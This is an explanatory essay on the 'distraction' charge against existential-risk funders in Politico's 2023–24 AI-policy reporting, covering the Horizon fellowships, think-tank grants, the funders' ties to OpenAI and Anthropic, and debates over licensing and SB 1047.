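# The "distraction" charge against existential-risk funders in Politico's reporting on AI policy

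## What Politico reported, and the three claims inside the charge

The "distraction" charge is critics' claim that a group of wealthy donors worried about existential risk turned lawmakers away from the present harms of AI by paying for staff and research in Washington. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The present harms are the biased decisions, surveillance, lost privacy, disinformation and damage to workers that come from AI systems already in use. The news outlet Politico set out the charge at length in a series of stories between September 2023 and February 2024.

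The donors are existential-risk funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly finance. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, part of which prioritizes existential risk. The critics Politico quoted at most length are AI ethics researchers, who work mainly on present harms and on who holds power over AI. They include Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Accelerationists, some of whom call themselves effective accelerationists or e/acc, want faster AI development with few restrictions and instead attack the same funders for slowing the technology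 down.

### The series

- On 14 September 2023 Laurie Clarke, in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, reported on the influence of effective altruism over the British government's AI policy.
- On 13 October Brendan Bordelon, who wrote the rest of the series from Washington, published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He found that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a little-known nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service.
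- On 3 December Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six more AI fellows in the Senate.
- In mid-December came *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key roles in Biden's AI order*. Staff of the RAND Corporation, one of the oldest American think tanks, had shaped parts of President Biden's October executive order on AI, and some of their colleagues were uneasy about RAND's work in the field.
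- On 30 December Bordelon described the effective altruists themselves in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which Politico also ran as *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*. He reported that they had spread through Congress, agencies and think tanks, and he collected the complaints of AI and biosecurity researchers who worked alongside them.
- In February 2024, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, he reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists. Each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023.

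Other outlets picked up the October story within days. Fortune (2023) presented it as a reminder of how open the American government is to special interests, and discussed it alongside the much-criticised lobbying of Amazon, Google and other large companies. By May 2024, Politico was reporting that industry lobbyists who opposed strict rules had gained the upper hand.

### How the Horizon fellowship worked

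The fellowship began under Open Philanthropy's name. In a call for applicants that closed in September 2021, Open Philanthropy described the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society as one of its top priorities, and looked for people interested in those effects who wanted to try policy work. Fellows in Congress could expect to research technology policy, educate members, prepare hearings and draft legislation. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the project and went on to lead the Horizon Institute when it became a separate body.

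Zwetsloot explained the steps in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington makes policy. They then talk with offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host agree on a match, Horizon funds one or two years of full-time work there. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, far less than an AI company would pay.

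Open Philanthropy lists the hosts of the fifteen fellows in the first group, in 2022. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies, and two to Congress, where one joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the other a Senate Commerce subcommittee. By October 2023, more fellows were working in Congress. Bordelon found a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity in the offices of Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan that would require companies to get government permission to develop the most advanced AI models, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

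What the fellows did in these posts is less clear. Young's spokesperson said that the fellow in his office worked on biosecurity and had little part in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows' projects included auditing AI tools for equity, which addresses present harms. Bordelon established that the fellows worked in important offices and that their duties could include writing bills, but he did not point to a bill that a fellow had steered from present harms to existential risk.

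Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. For assignments to federal agencies, the regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, require a nonprofit to first obtain certification that services such as research or advice to governments are one of its principal functions. An agency head can then make an assignment for up to two years. The Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* says the agency may pay all, part or none of the cost. The claim that the Act also applies to congressional offices rests on Bordelon's account.

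The objections were therefore ethical. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He called the Horizon case a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. In 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, took up the complaint. He named Moskovitz and wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be serving "their organizations' funders and not the American people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

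Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship serves no policy agenda, and that Horizon does not select fellows based on their views on long-term AI risk or steer them towards particular congressional offices. Horizon had a written policy of refusing money from donors who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that even in the first year the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

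Some documents cast some doubt on these answers. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though the foundation also welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that outside advisers would "help us review" applications and that any extension of a fellowship would require its own agreement. Levine's account could still be true, since he also said that Horizon's founders started the programme as consultants to the foundation, and they may have written in its name. But an applicant in 2021 would have had good reason to think that Open Philanthropy was choosing the fellows.

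Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from its first funder, but tax filings allow a rough estimate. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million in gifts for 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and $140,000 from all other donors. Horizon's independence at the time of the series therefore depended on its own rules and hardly at all on having a range of donors. The Horizon Fellowship has outlasted the controversy, and in August 2026 it was taking applications for 2027 placements.

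### The think tank grants and the executive order

The first group of fellows cost $2.87 million, which Politico reported as "nearly $3 million". Think tanks received far more. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Politico and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, both reported a further $42 million in 2021, but the foundation's own entries for that year are $8 million in January and $38.9 million in August. CSET spokesperson Tessa Baker told Bordelon that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research, some of which dealt with the harms of AI in use.

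Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which explains the first of these grants, lists the risk that CSET would draw attention to AI too early and bring on premature, harmful regulation. This is some evidence against the view that the foundation wanted strict rules from the outset. A critic could reply that a funder afraid of early regulation is exactly what the charge describes. By 2023, however, several people and institutions the foundation had funded were asking for regulation of the most advanced models.

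Open Philanthropy gave RAND, which Matheny went on to lead, $5.5 million in April 2023 and a second grant, for biosecurity, in May, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Politico put the May grant at $10 million, but Open Philanthropy lists it as $14 million. Bordelon described the April grant as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the foundation's name for its whole AI programme. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny put that grant towards a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. The foundation gave RAND another $10.5 million in October 2023, under the title *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

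Bordelon discussed RAND's part in the executive order, also issued in October, with a colleague, Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter. Some of the RAND staff who shaped parts of the order had come to the think tank from the Biden administration the year before. Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting at which other employees voiced concern, and some at RAND feared that the think tank was being used to put the movement's ideas into policy. He said people were troubled by the link to an ideological movement with ties to the leading AI companies; he did not find RAND's closeness to government unusual in itself. Two weeks later, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, he credited RAND with "a crucial role in drafting" the order, a stronger phrase than the newsletter's.

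The sequence of events leaves the effect of the grants uncertain. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND information scientist, had both worked in the Biden White House before the 2023 gifts, so they did not need Open Philanthropy's money to be heard there. Alstott was already promoting a licensing proposal in April 2023, when he sent it to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, and wrote that about 40 congressional staffers had seen it. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Bordelon that the document was not final, that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing RAND's analysis, and that analysts "can, and should" study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

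### Tech-company money in the same offices

The 3 December story makes the pattern harder to interpret. Its six Senate fellows came through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has placed fellows in government for fifty years. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, proposed the programme over dinner in July and helped raise the money. The five AI companies supplied about 35 per cent of it and, according to AAAS, had no say in choosing the fellows.

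Two of these fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. Bordelon reported the same fear as in October, that Congress would lose sight of rules against biased or inaccurate AI systems, but this time the suspected cause was companies protecting their products rather than belief in existential risk. Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the programme, so the two sources of funding overlapped. Anyone who wanted to show that Open Philanthropy's fellows had turned these offices away from present harms would have to separate their effect from that of the industry's fellows. A simpler explanation for the presence of both groups is that Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has paid for little technical staff since, so its members take the experts whom others will fund.

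### Politico's voice and its sources' voices

Bordelon mostly attributed the charge to critics. In the February story, "detractors" "see the whole enterprise as a diversion", and in the December portrait, AI and biosecurity researchers claim that the movement's backers are trying to distract Washington. But in the subheading of the October story, Politico wrote in its own voice that the network was "potentially boxing out other worries and benefiting top AI companies". The word "potentially" is important there, because the article includes predictions from Raji, Venkatasubramanian and others about what would happen to present harms, but no case in which it had happened.

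Bordelon went further in the newsletter. When Schreckinger asked whether the influence effort was altruism or ordinary industry lobbying, he said he did not think it was "an either/or", and that even critics thought most of these people were true believers. He then said one easy way to explain the money was that the focus on civilisation-ending dangers "is a deliberate distraction" from rules on privacy, bias and copyright. These two remarks are hard to reconcile unless the true believers and the people creating the distraction are different people.

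### The attention, funding and motive claims

Much of the confusion comes from treating the charge as one statement, when it contains at least three.

The attention claim is that talk of existential risk draws lawmakers' and the public's attention away from present harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that existential-risk concerns "have often eclipsed the long list of material harms" in policy fights. The claim is about what people in power noticed and acted on, so the evidence for or against it is in hearings, bills and press coverage.

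The funding claim is that existential-risk grants draw researchers, staff and institutions away from work on present harms. The closest Politico comes to first-hand testimony is in biosecurity, where Nancy Connell, a researcher at Rutgers University, told Bordelon that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic in order to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre denied that existential threats directed its work and said its work on large-scale biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant. To settle such a dispute, one would want to know what the same people would have studied without the money.

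The motive claim is that existential-risk talk serves leading AI companies by delaying rules that would bind them or by hampering rivals. In its weak form, the claim is only that the companies benefit; the strong form adds that the talk is meant to benefit them. Levine denied one version of the strong form when he told Bordelon that it was "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

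A Senate hearing shows how one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. In September 2023 Alstott testified to a subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity, and Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". If the senators would otherwise have spent the session on biased hiring software, the attention claim would be true of that session. The funding claim would still be false if no grant had drawn anyone away from research on hiring software. The motive claim would also be false if Alstott and the funders sincerely feared an engineered plague and the hearing didn't help any AI company by weakening a rival or delaying regulation.

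## The ethics researchers' argument that present harms are crowded out

Most of the AI and biosecurity researchers who complained to Bordelon accepted that AI might one day pose an existential risk, but they objected to the priority it was given. They argued that Congress has little attention to spare for technology, and that lawmakers were giving it to the danger with the weaker evidence. The claim about funding, unlike this one about attention, also requires the premise that donors' money changes what researchers study and what they are willing to say.

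### Congress's limited attention

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Venkatasubramanian described a sense among researchers that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". If so, a law to prevent extinction would replace a law on biased hiring software, not just delay it.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, made a more general version of the argument. It argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can think about only so many dangers. It added that people take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so public concern tends to gather around one topic. It compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which societies spend little because more likely problems come first. One of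 the four writers was a Google vice president, so ethics researchers were not the only people making the argument.

Richards and colleagues disagreed with the Center for AI Safety, which had just published a statement calling extinction risk from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not think the risk belonged in that group, but they wanted some research on it to continue.

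The usual reply is that Washington can do both. RAND's spokesman said this of analysts, which does not quite answer the argument, because the Senate cannot add weeks to its calendar the way a think tank can hire analysts. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, and an ally of the effective altruists, said it of Washington itself. At least one example supports him. In April 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from letting an AI launch a nuclear weapon on its own, and Richards and colleagues named much the same rule as one that everybody could support. They thought other rules would conflict. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help to contain a future superintelligence, but they could also hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or to prevent monopolies.

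Another reply is that worry about one AI risk spreads to others. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) think this is likely, because existential risk is so broad that anyone who studies it has to consider many ways AI can go wrong. They call the evidence "suggestive". Richards and colleagues conceded that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers to AI safety, but they feared that such an emotive issue might backfire.

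It is also unclear how much of the "one shot" the existential-risk groups captured. An anonymous researcher in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* said that sheer repetition was pushing lawmakers towards existential risk, but also that scary hyperbole works only for the first two meetings and that an issue "falls off their mind" unless someone brings policymakers something to do about it. These remarks are consistent, since licensing was something to do, but they suggest that the effect depended more on concrete proposals than on fear.

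### The evidence for each kind of risk

The critics objected because they thought lawmakers were giving their limited attention to the less well-supported danger. At a House hearing in October 2023, Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" and said they should not rank above concrete concerns such as bias, privacy and disinformation. Venkatasubramanian asked how likely the predicted disasters were, and on what basis anyone claimed to know. The anonymous researcher said Washington had "skipped entirely" the research into whether there is a risk at all.

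Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that data on catastrophes are "inherently limited because they haven't happened yet". He said people had derided the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative, and when COVID came the foundation wished it had done more sooner. He is right that a lack of past cases does not make a danger unreal, but pandemics had killed millions of people before 2020, which gave forecasters some record to work from. No such record exists for extinction by AI. Richards and colleagues raised this difficulty by drawing a comparison to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is bad enough, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, so the argument stops depending on evidence.

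Raji also made a narrower objection that later results can test. Researchers funded by Open Philanthropy had suggested that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could help people make bioweapons faster. Raji replied that anyone could find the same material with a search engine, and that there was "nothing exceptional" about getting it from a language model. Two anonymous biosecurity researchers told Bordelon they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would add much to the danger.

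By 2025 the leading companies were no longer willing to assume this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe biological harm. Neither decision is evidence that anyone gained a dangerous ability.

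Two comparisons of AI models with the internet bear more directly on what Raji said. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The research group Active Site found no such advantage in laboratory work. In its randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the laboratory work of recreating a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain.

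Raji's objection no longer holds for written guidance, where models do offer novices more than a search engine does. For laboratory work, it held up surprisingly well against the models of mid-2025, though stronger ones have appeared since. A weaker form of the wider premise still holds. Biased decisions and false arrests have happened to people, whereas the case for AI-assisted plague rests on tests and projections, and even a plague that killed millions would fall short of extinction. But it is no longer fair to call the biological part of the worry "science fiction".

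### What money can change

Nancy Connell's account of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is the most specific evidence for the funding claim. She claimed her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to work on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant ignoring other topics.

The centre's denial was about existential threats. Its spokesperson added that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study them, and had not paid for its one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology. Much of this does not address Connell's complaint, which was about catastrophic risks. A pandemic can kill tens of millions of people without threatening the species, so her account and the denial could both be true. The centre's stronger point is that it did such work before its first grant, in 2016, which suggests that the foundation chose a centre that already shared its interests. Only a record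 of the centre's projects before and after 2016 could show whether its other work then shrank.

Connell gave her name, but several other researchers would not. One feared blowback from funders linked to effective altruism, another feared losing money, and two feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations. Their anonymity is decent evidence that some people in a small field were afraid to criticise a large donor, but not that the donor ever punished a critic. Showing that would take a verifiable case of a withdrawn grant or a lost job. Readers also cannot tell whether these people had lost out in competition for the same grants, or how typical they were. The two at funded organisations kept their doubts about AI and bioweapons despite the movement's money, though by their own account it affected what they would say under their own names.

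Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, described a smaller effect on the record. He had watched effective altruism spread at Berkeley as donors put money into it, and he stopped calling his field "AI safety" because it had become "a tainted word". He still works on the same subject but now prefers to call it "systems safety".

Open Philanthropy denied paying for agreement. Levine said that its grantees in AI policy included "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks", and Berger said it was a mistake to read the foundation's focus as "a dismissal of all other research". CSET, the Georgetown centre that depends almost entirely on the foundation, has worked on present harms, which gives Levine some support. But a funder can still shift a field by choosing which questions to pay for, such as AI and pandemics, even if some of the researchers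 it pays disagree with it.

The critics' case also has a gap. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Such funding gives one side more voices, but it pulls people away from present harms only if they would otherwise have worked on them, and many of the new posts might not have existed without the donors. Raji's complaint that the other side was "much more coordinated" is likewise about relative strength. Groups concerned with civil rights were still organising. In late September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill about existing AI systems, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

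### Hammond's reversal and Lieu's complaint

Hammond reversed the charge, telling Bordelon that questions about whether facial recognition works worse on darker skin rest on "cherry-picked examples" and are a "major distraction" from efforts to regulate AI. He added that billions of dollars had gone into "woke" politics over three years, and spoke of "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists", meaning activists whose movement only looks spontaneous.

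This is hard to reconcile with his own view that Washington can deal with near-term and existential risks at the same time. Complaints about facial recognition can be a distraction only if attention is scarce, which is what Venkatasubramanian said. The only remaining disagreement is then over which risks deserve that attention. Hammond's remark about money also resembles the critics' funding claim with the donors swapped.

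Lieu's evidence is more useful because advocates approached him directly. At a Capitol Hill film screening in November 2023, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, urged him to clamp down on open-source AI models. He made no commitment. Minutes later he told Bordelon he believed the people warning of existential threats were sincere, but "very few" came to him asking for rules on biased facial recognition. He said tech-funded groups talked about their own issues but not others they should also raise.

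That shows what reached one congressman's office, but not that Lieu or Congress did less about facial recognition as a result. His refusal to commit suggests that the lobbying had limits. Several of the lawmakers who resisted the focus on extinction, including Booker, Foushee and Vice President Kamala Harris, are Black. Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, found this unsurprising because, she said, most of the near-term harms are "experimented upon Black communities". A year in which Congress focuses on other issues harms those communities even if nobody intended it.

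### A formal version of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstructed the "Distraction Argument" as premises and a conclusion, drawing on popular writing that included a 2023 editorial in Nature. By their summary, the editorial criticized doomsday talk for feeding a race between nations that brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and for letting a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

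The first premise of their version is that talk of existential risk has four effects. They doubt each of them:

- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply.
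- **Executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves.** Executives are prominent, but academics and civil society figures also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries by playing risks down.
- **Companies steer discussion towards future risks.** Google's chief executive publicly called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Companies that frightened the public would also risk more regulation now.
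- **Politicians write laws about future AI.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

The second premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, though they allow for "some" distraction. For instance, removing bias from training data may seem urgent to someone worried about current systems but pointless to someone worried about extinction. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

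Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which was lobbying Lieu. That is a reason to check the paper's reasoning, which is given in full, and some of it is weaker than the verdict suggests. The Gemini episode embarrassed Google in public, so it is weak evidence about harms that customers never see, such as a rejected job application. Newsom's veto shows that a governor can resist a bill on catastrophic risk, but legislators had already spent time on the bill. The reply about ChatGPT is stronger because the critics offered no evidence that talk of extinction had brought in the money.

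More seriously, this is only part of what Politico's sources argued. Swoboda and colleagues mention diverted "resources" when they introduce the argument, but none of their premises concerns grants, fellows or researchers who change topic. Someone could accept their whole analysis and still believe Connell. They also have no premise about the shortage of congressional time, which was Venkatasubramanian's main reason for alarm, and they don't address his complaint that the network's influence was "all kind of hidden".

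### The charge in autumn 2026

In 2023 the critics were mostly accusing donors and the people they paid. By September 2026 many of the warnings came openly from inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, answered in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI was already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. He thought Coxon was a good witness to what people in the laboratories believe, but doubted that Coxon had the expertise for everything else he said.

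This weakens the old view that outsiders planted the worry in Washington. It also gives critics an easier target, because the people warning about AI now include those who sell it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes that argument in its title. In The Intercept, Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) says that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" while executives get rich. The list of neglected harms has also changed since 2023, when bias, privacy and copyright led it.

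Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has made the charge in both periods. In June 2023 she called extinction talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. In a September 2026 interview with WIRED, quoted online by Dave Moskovitz (2026; not the Facebook co-founder), she compared a misbehaving model to a collapsed bridge. When a bridge collapses, she said, people ask who built it so badly, not why it "decided" to collapse. The comparison makes the attention claim more specific, because it identifies the maker's responsibility as something that talk of rogue AI may obscure.

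In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that company leaders wanted "self-policing" to escape liability under existing laws. A month later she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that they had been "amping up this rhetoric" ahead of planned share sales and defence contracts, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. She called the whole thing "the same old, same old, basically, with more money". Her explanation is hard to test because it covers both selling and not selling shares.

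Others restated the complaint without treating the warnings as a ruse. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *AI's existential crisis* that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risks from their own technology. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but he feared that panic about it would leave no room to discuss jobs, schools, or policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them. Mollick uses AI "for everything" and wants more attention to its benefits, so by 2026 the complaint had supporters well outside the camp that made it in 2023.

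The funding claim had changed more. Connell and the anonymous researchers had worried about philanthropists. Satyanarayana (2026) interviewed Gebru for Scientific American in *Timnit Gebru* and asked what American science needed to change. Gebru said that research incentives must be "decoupled from corporations or the military", and that the money "needs to come from a different place".

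## The argument that AI alarm serves big companies, and why opposed camps share it

Lawmakers could neglect present harms without anyone profiting from it. The motive claim adds a beneficiary, and its reasoning runs as follows:

1. The funders have financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. The rules that many of their grantees favour would burden those companies' rivals more than the companies themselves. The usual examples are licensing and limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify.
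3. Alarm about extinction makes such rules more likely.
4. The alarm therefore helps the leading companies.

The weak form of the argument is that AI alarm benefits big companies, and the strong form adds that this benefit is intended. Another version is that alarm about the distant future delays rules that would cost AI companies money now.

### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon described money moving both ways between Moskovitz and OpenAI. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. A year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Levine said the grant paid for safety work and bought no shares. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

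The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members in 2023, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Matheny of RAND had joined the trust that oversees Anthropic, and RAND called him "financially disinterested". Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. So at least two people, Moskovitz and Karnofsky's wife, held stakes that would gain value as Anthropic grew.

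Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns would go back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer is better than a promise because it removes his personal gain. But the charity still gains when Anthropic's value rises, and the sums are now much larger. The New York Times, quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, expected the investment to be worth billions when Anthropic went public in November 2026. It also reported that Moskovitz had repeatedly worried on social media that the company was moving too fast for society to control. That would be an odd way to promote an investment, though some critics now think such warnings are a form of advertising.

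Money may soon flow the other way, from people at Anthropic to Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and a likely channel for much of the new philanthropy.

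Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he led the 2026 revision of its policy for managing dangerous models. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, quotes him in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* as writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Some reviewers have anticipated this conflict of interest. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

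Some people who fear extinction also question the funders' motives because of these ties. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) likewise argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. The critics in Politico made almost the opposite accusation, that the funders helped Anthropic by sounding the alarm. The two accusations are compatible only if the funders prefer rules that a leading company can accept, which are stricter than its rivals want but well short of a halt. Neither accusation comes with direct evidence that the funders chose their grants to help Anthropic.

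### Whether licensing would protect the leaders

Altman had urged Congress to require licences for the most advanced AI. Raji objected that only "a subset of companies" could cope with such a system and that it would entrench "existing monopolies". Venkatasubramanian summarised the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." He thought any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies.

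Levine replied that rules for frontier models, the most advanced ones, would instead burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that start-ups and independent researchers who build less dangerous systems would gain an advantage because they would not have to comply.

Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on which smaller companies are meant. Suppose a licence costs $10 million in testing, legal work and delay. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it. A start-up that builds a tool for dentists would spend nothing, as Levine said. But a challenger with $50 million in revenue that wants to build a frontier model would spend a fifth of it, and that is the company that could take business from the leaders. Raji's objection is therefore strong for competition at the frontier but weak for the rest of the industry. It gets stronger if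 lawmakers set the threshold low, or leave it in place while ordinary models grow past it.

Limits on open models fit the critics' theory better. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they keep on their own computers, so a ban on openly releasing powerful models would change little for them. It would restrict Meta and IBM, which were promoting open models in 2023.

The companies' own behaviour is mixed evidence. Licensing was supposed to enrich Anthropic, in which Moskovitz held shares, but Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's chief executive did want licensing, but OpenAI had received a grant from Open Philanthropy and given it no equity. Anthropic could still benefit from a rule its co-founder opposed, but Clark's statement is evidence against a joint plan.

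California's SB 1047 later provided a partial test of this argument. The 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, which Newsom vetoed, would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it, according to the AI Now Institute. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support, writing that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Altman had told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against what AI Now called a minor safety provision. Most leading companies did not appear to see rules for frontier models as an advantage. However, SB 1047 was not a licensing law, and a company might oppose paperwork for itself but still welcome a barrier that keeps competitors out.

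AI Now sees the episode as support for the version about delay. In its account, companies said they were concerned about safety while binding rules were a long way off, then dropped that concern when a bill came close to passing. The safety work that governments took up was mostly voluntary, and companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic helped shape it. This is the more persuasive version of the weak form because it fits what the companies did after 2023. It doesn't settle whether Congress would have passed a privacy or anti-bias law if nobody had mentioned extinction.

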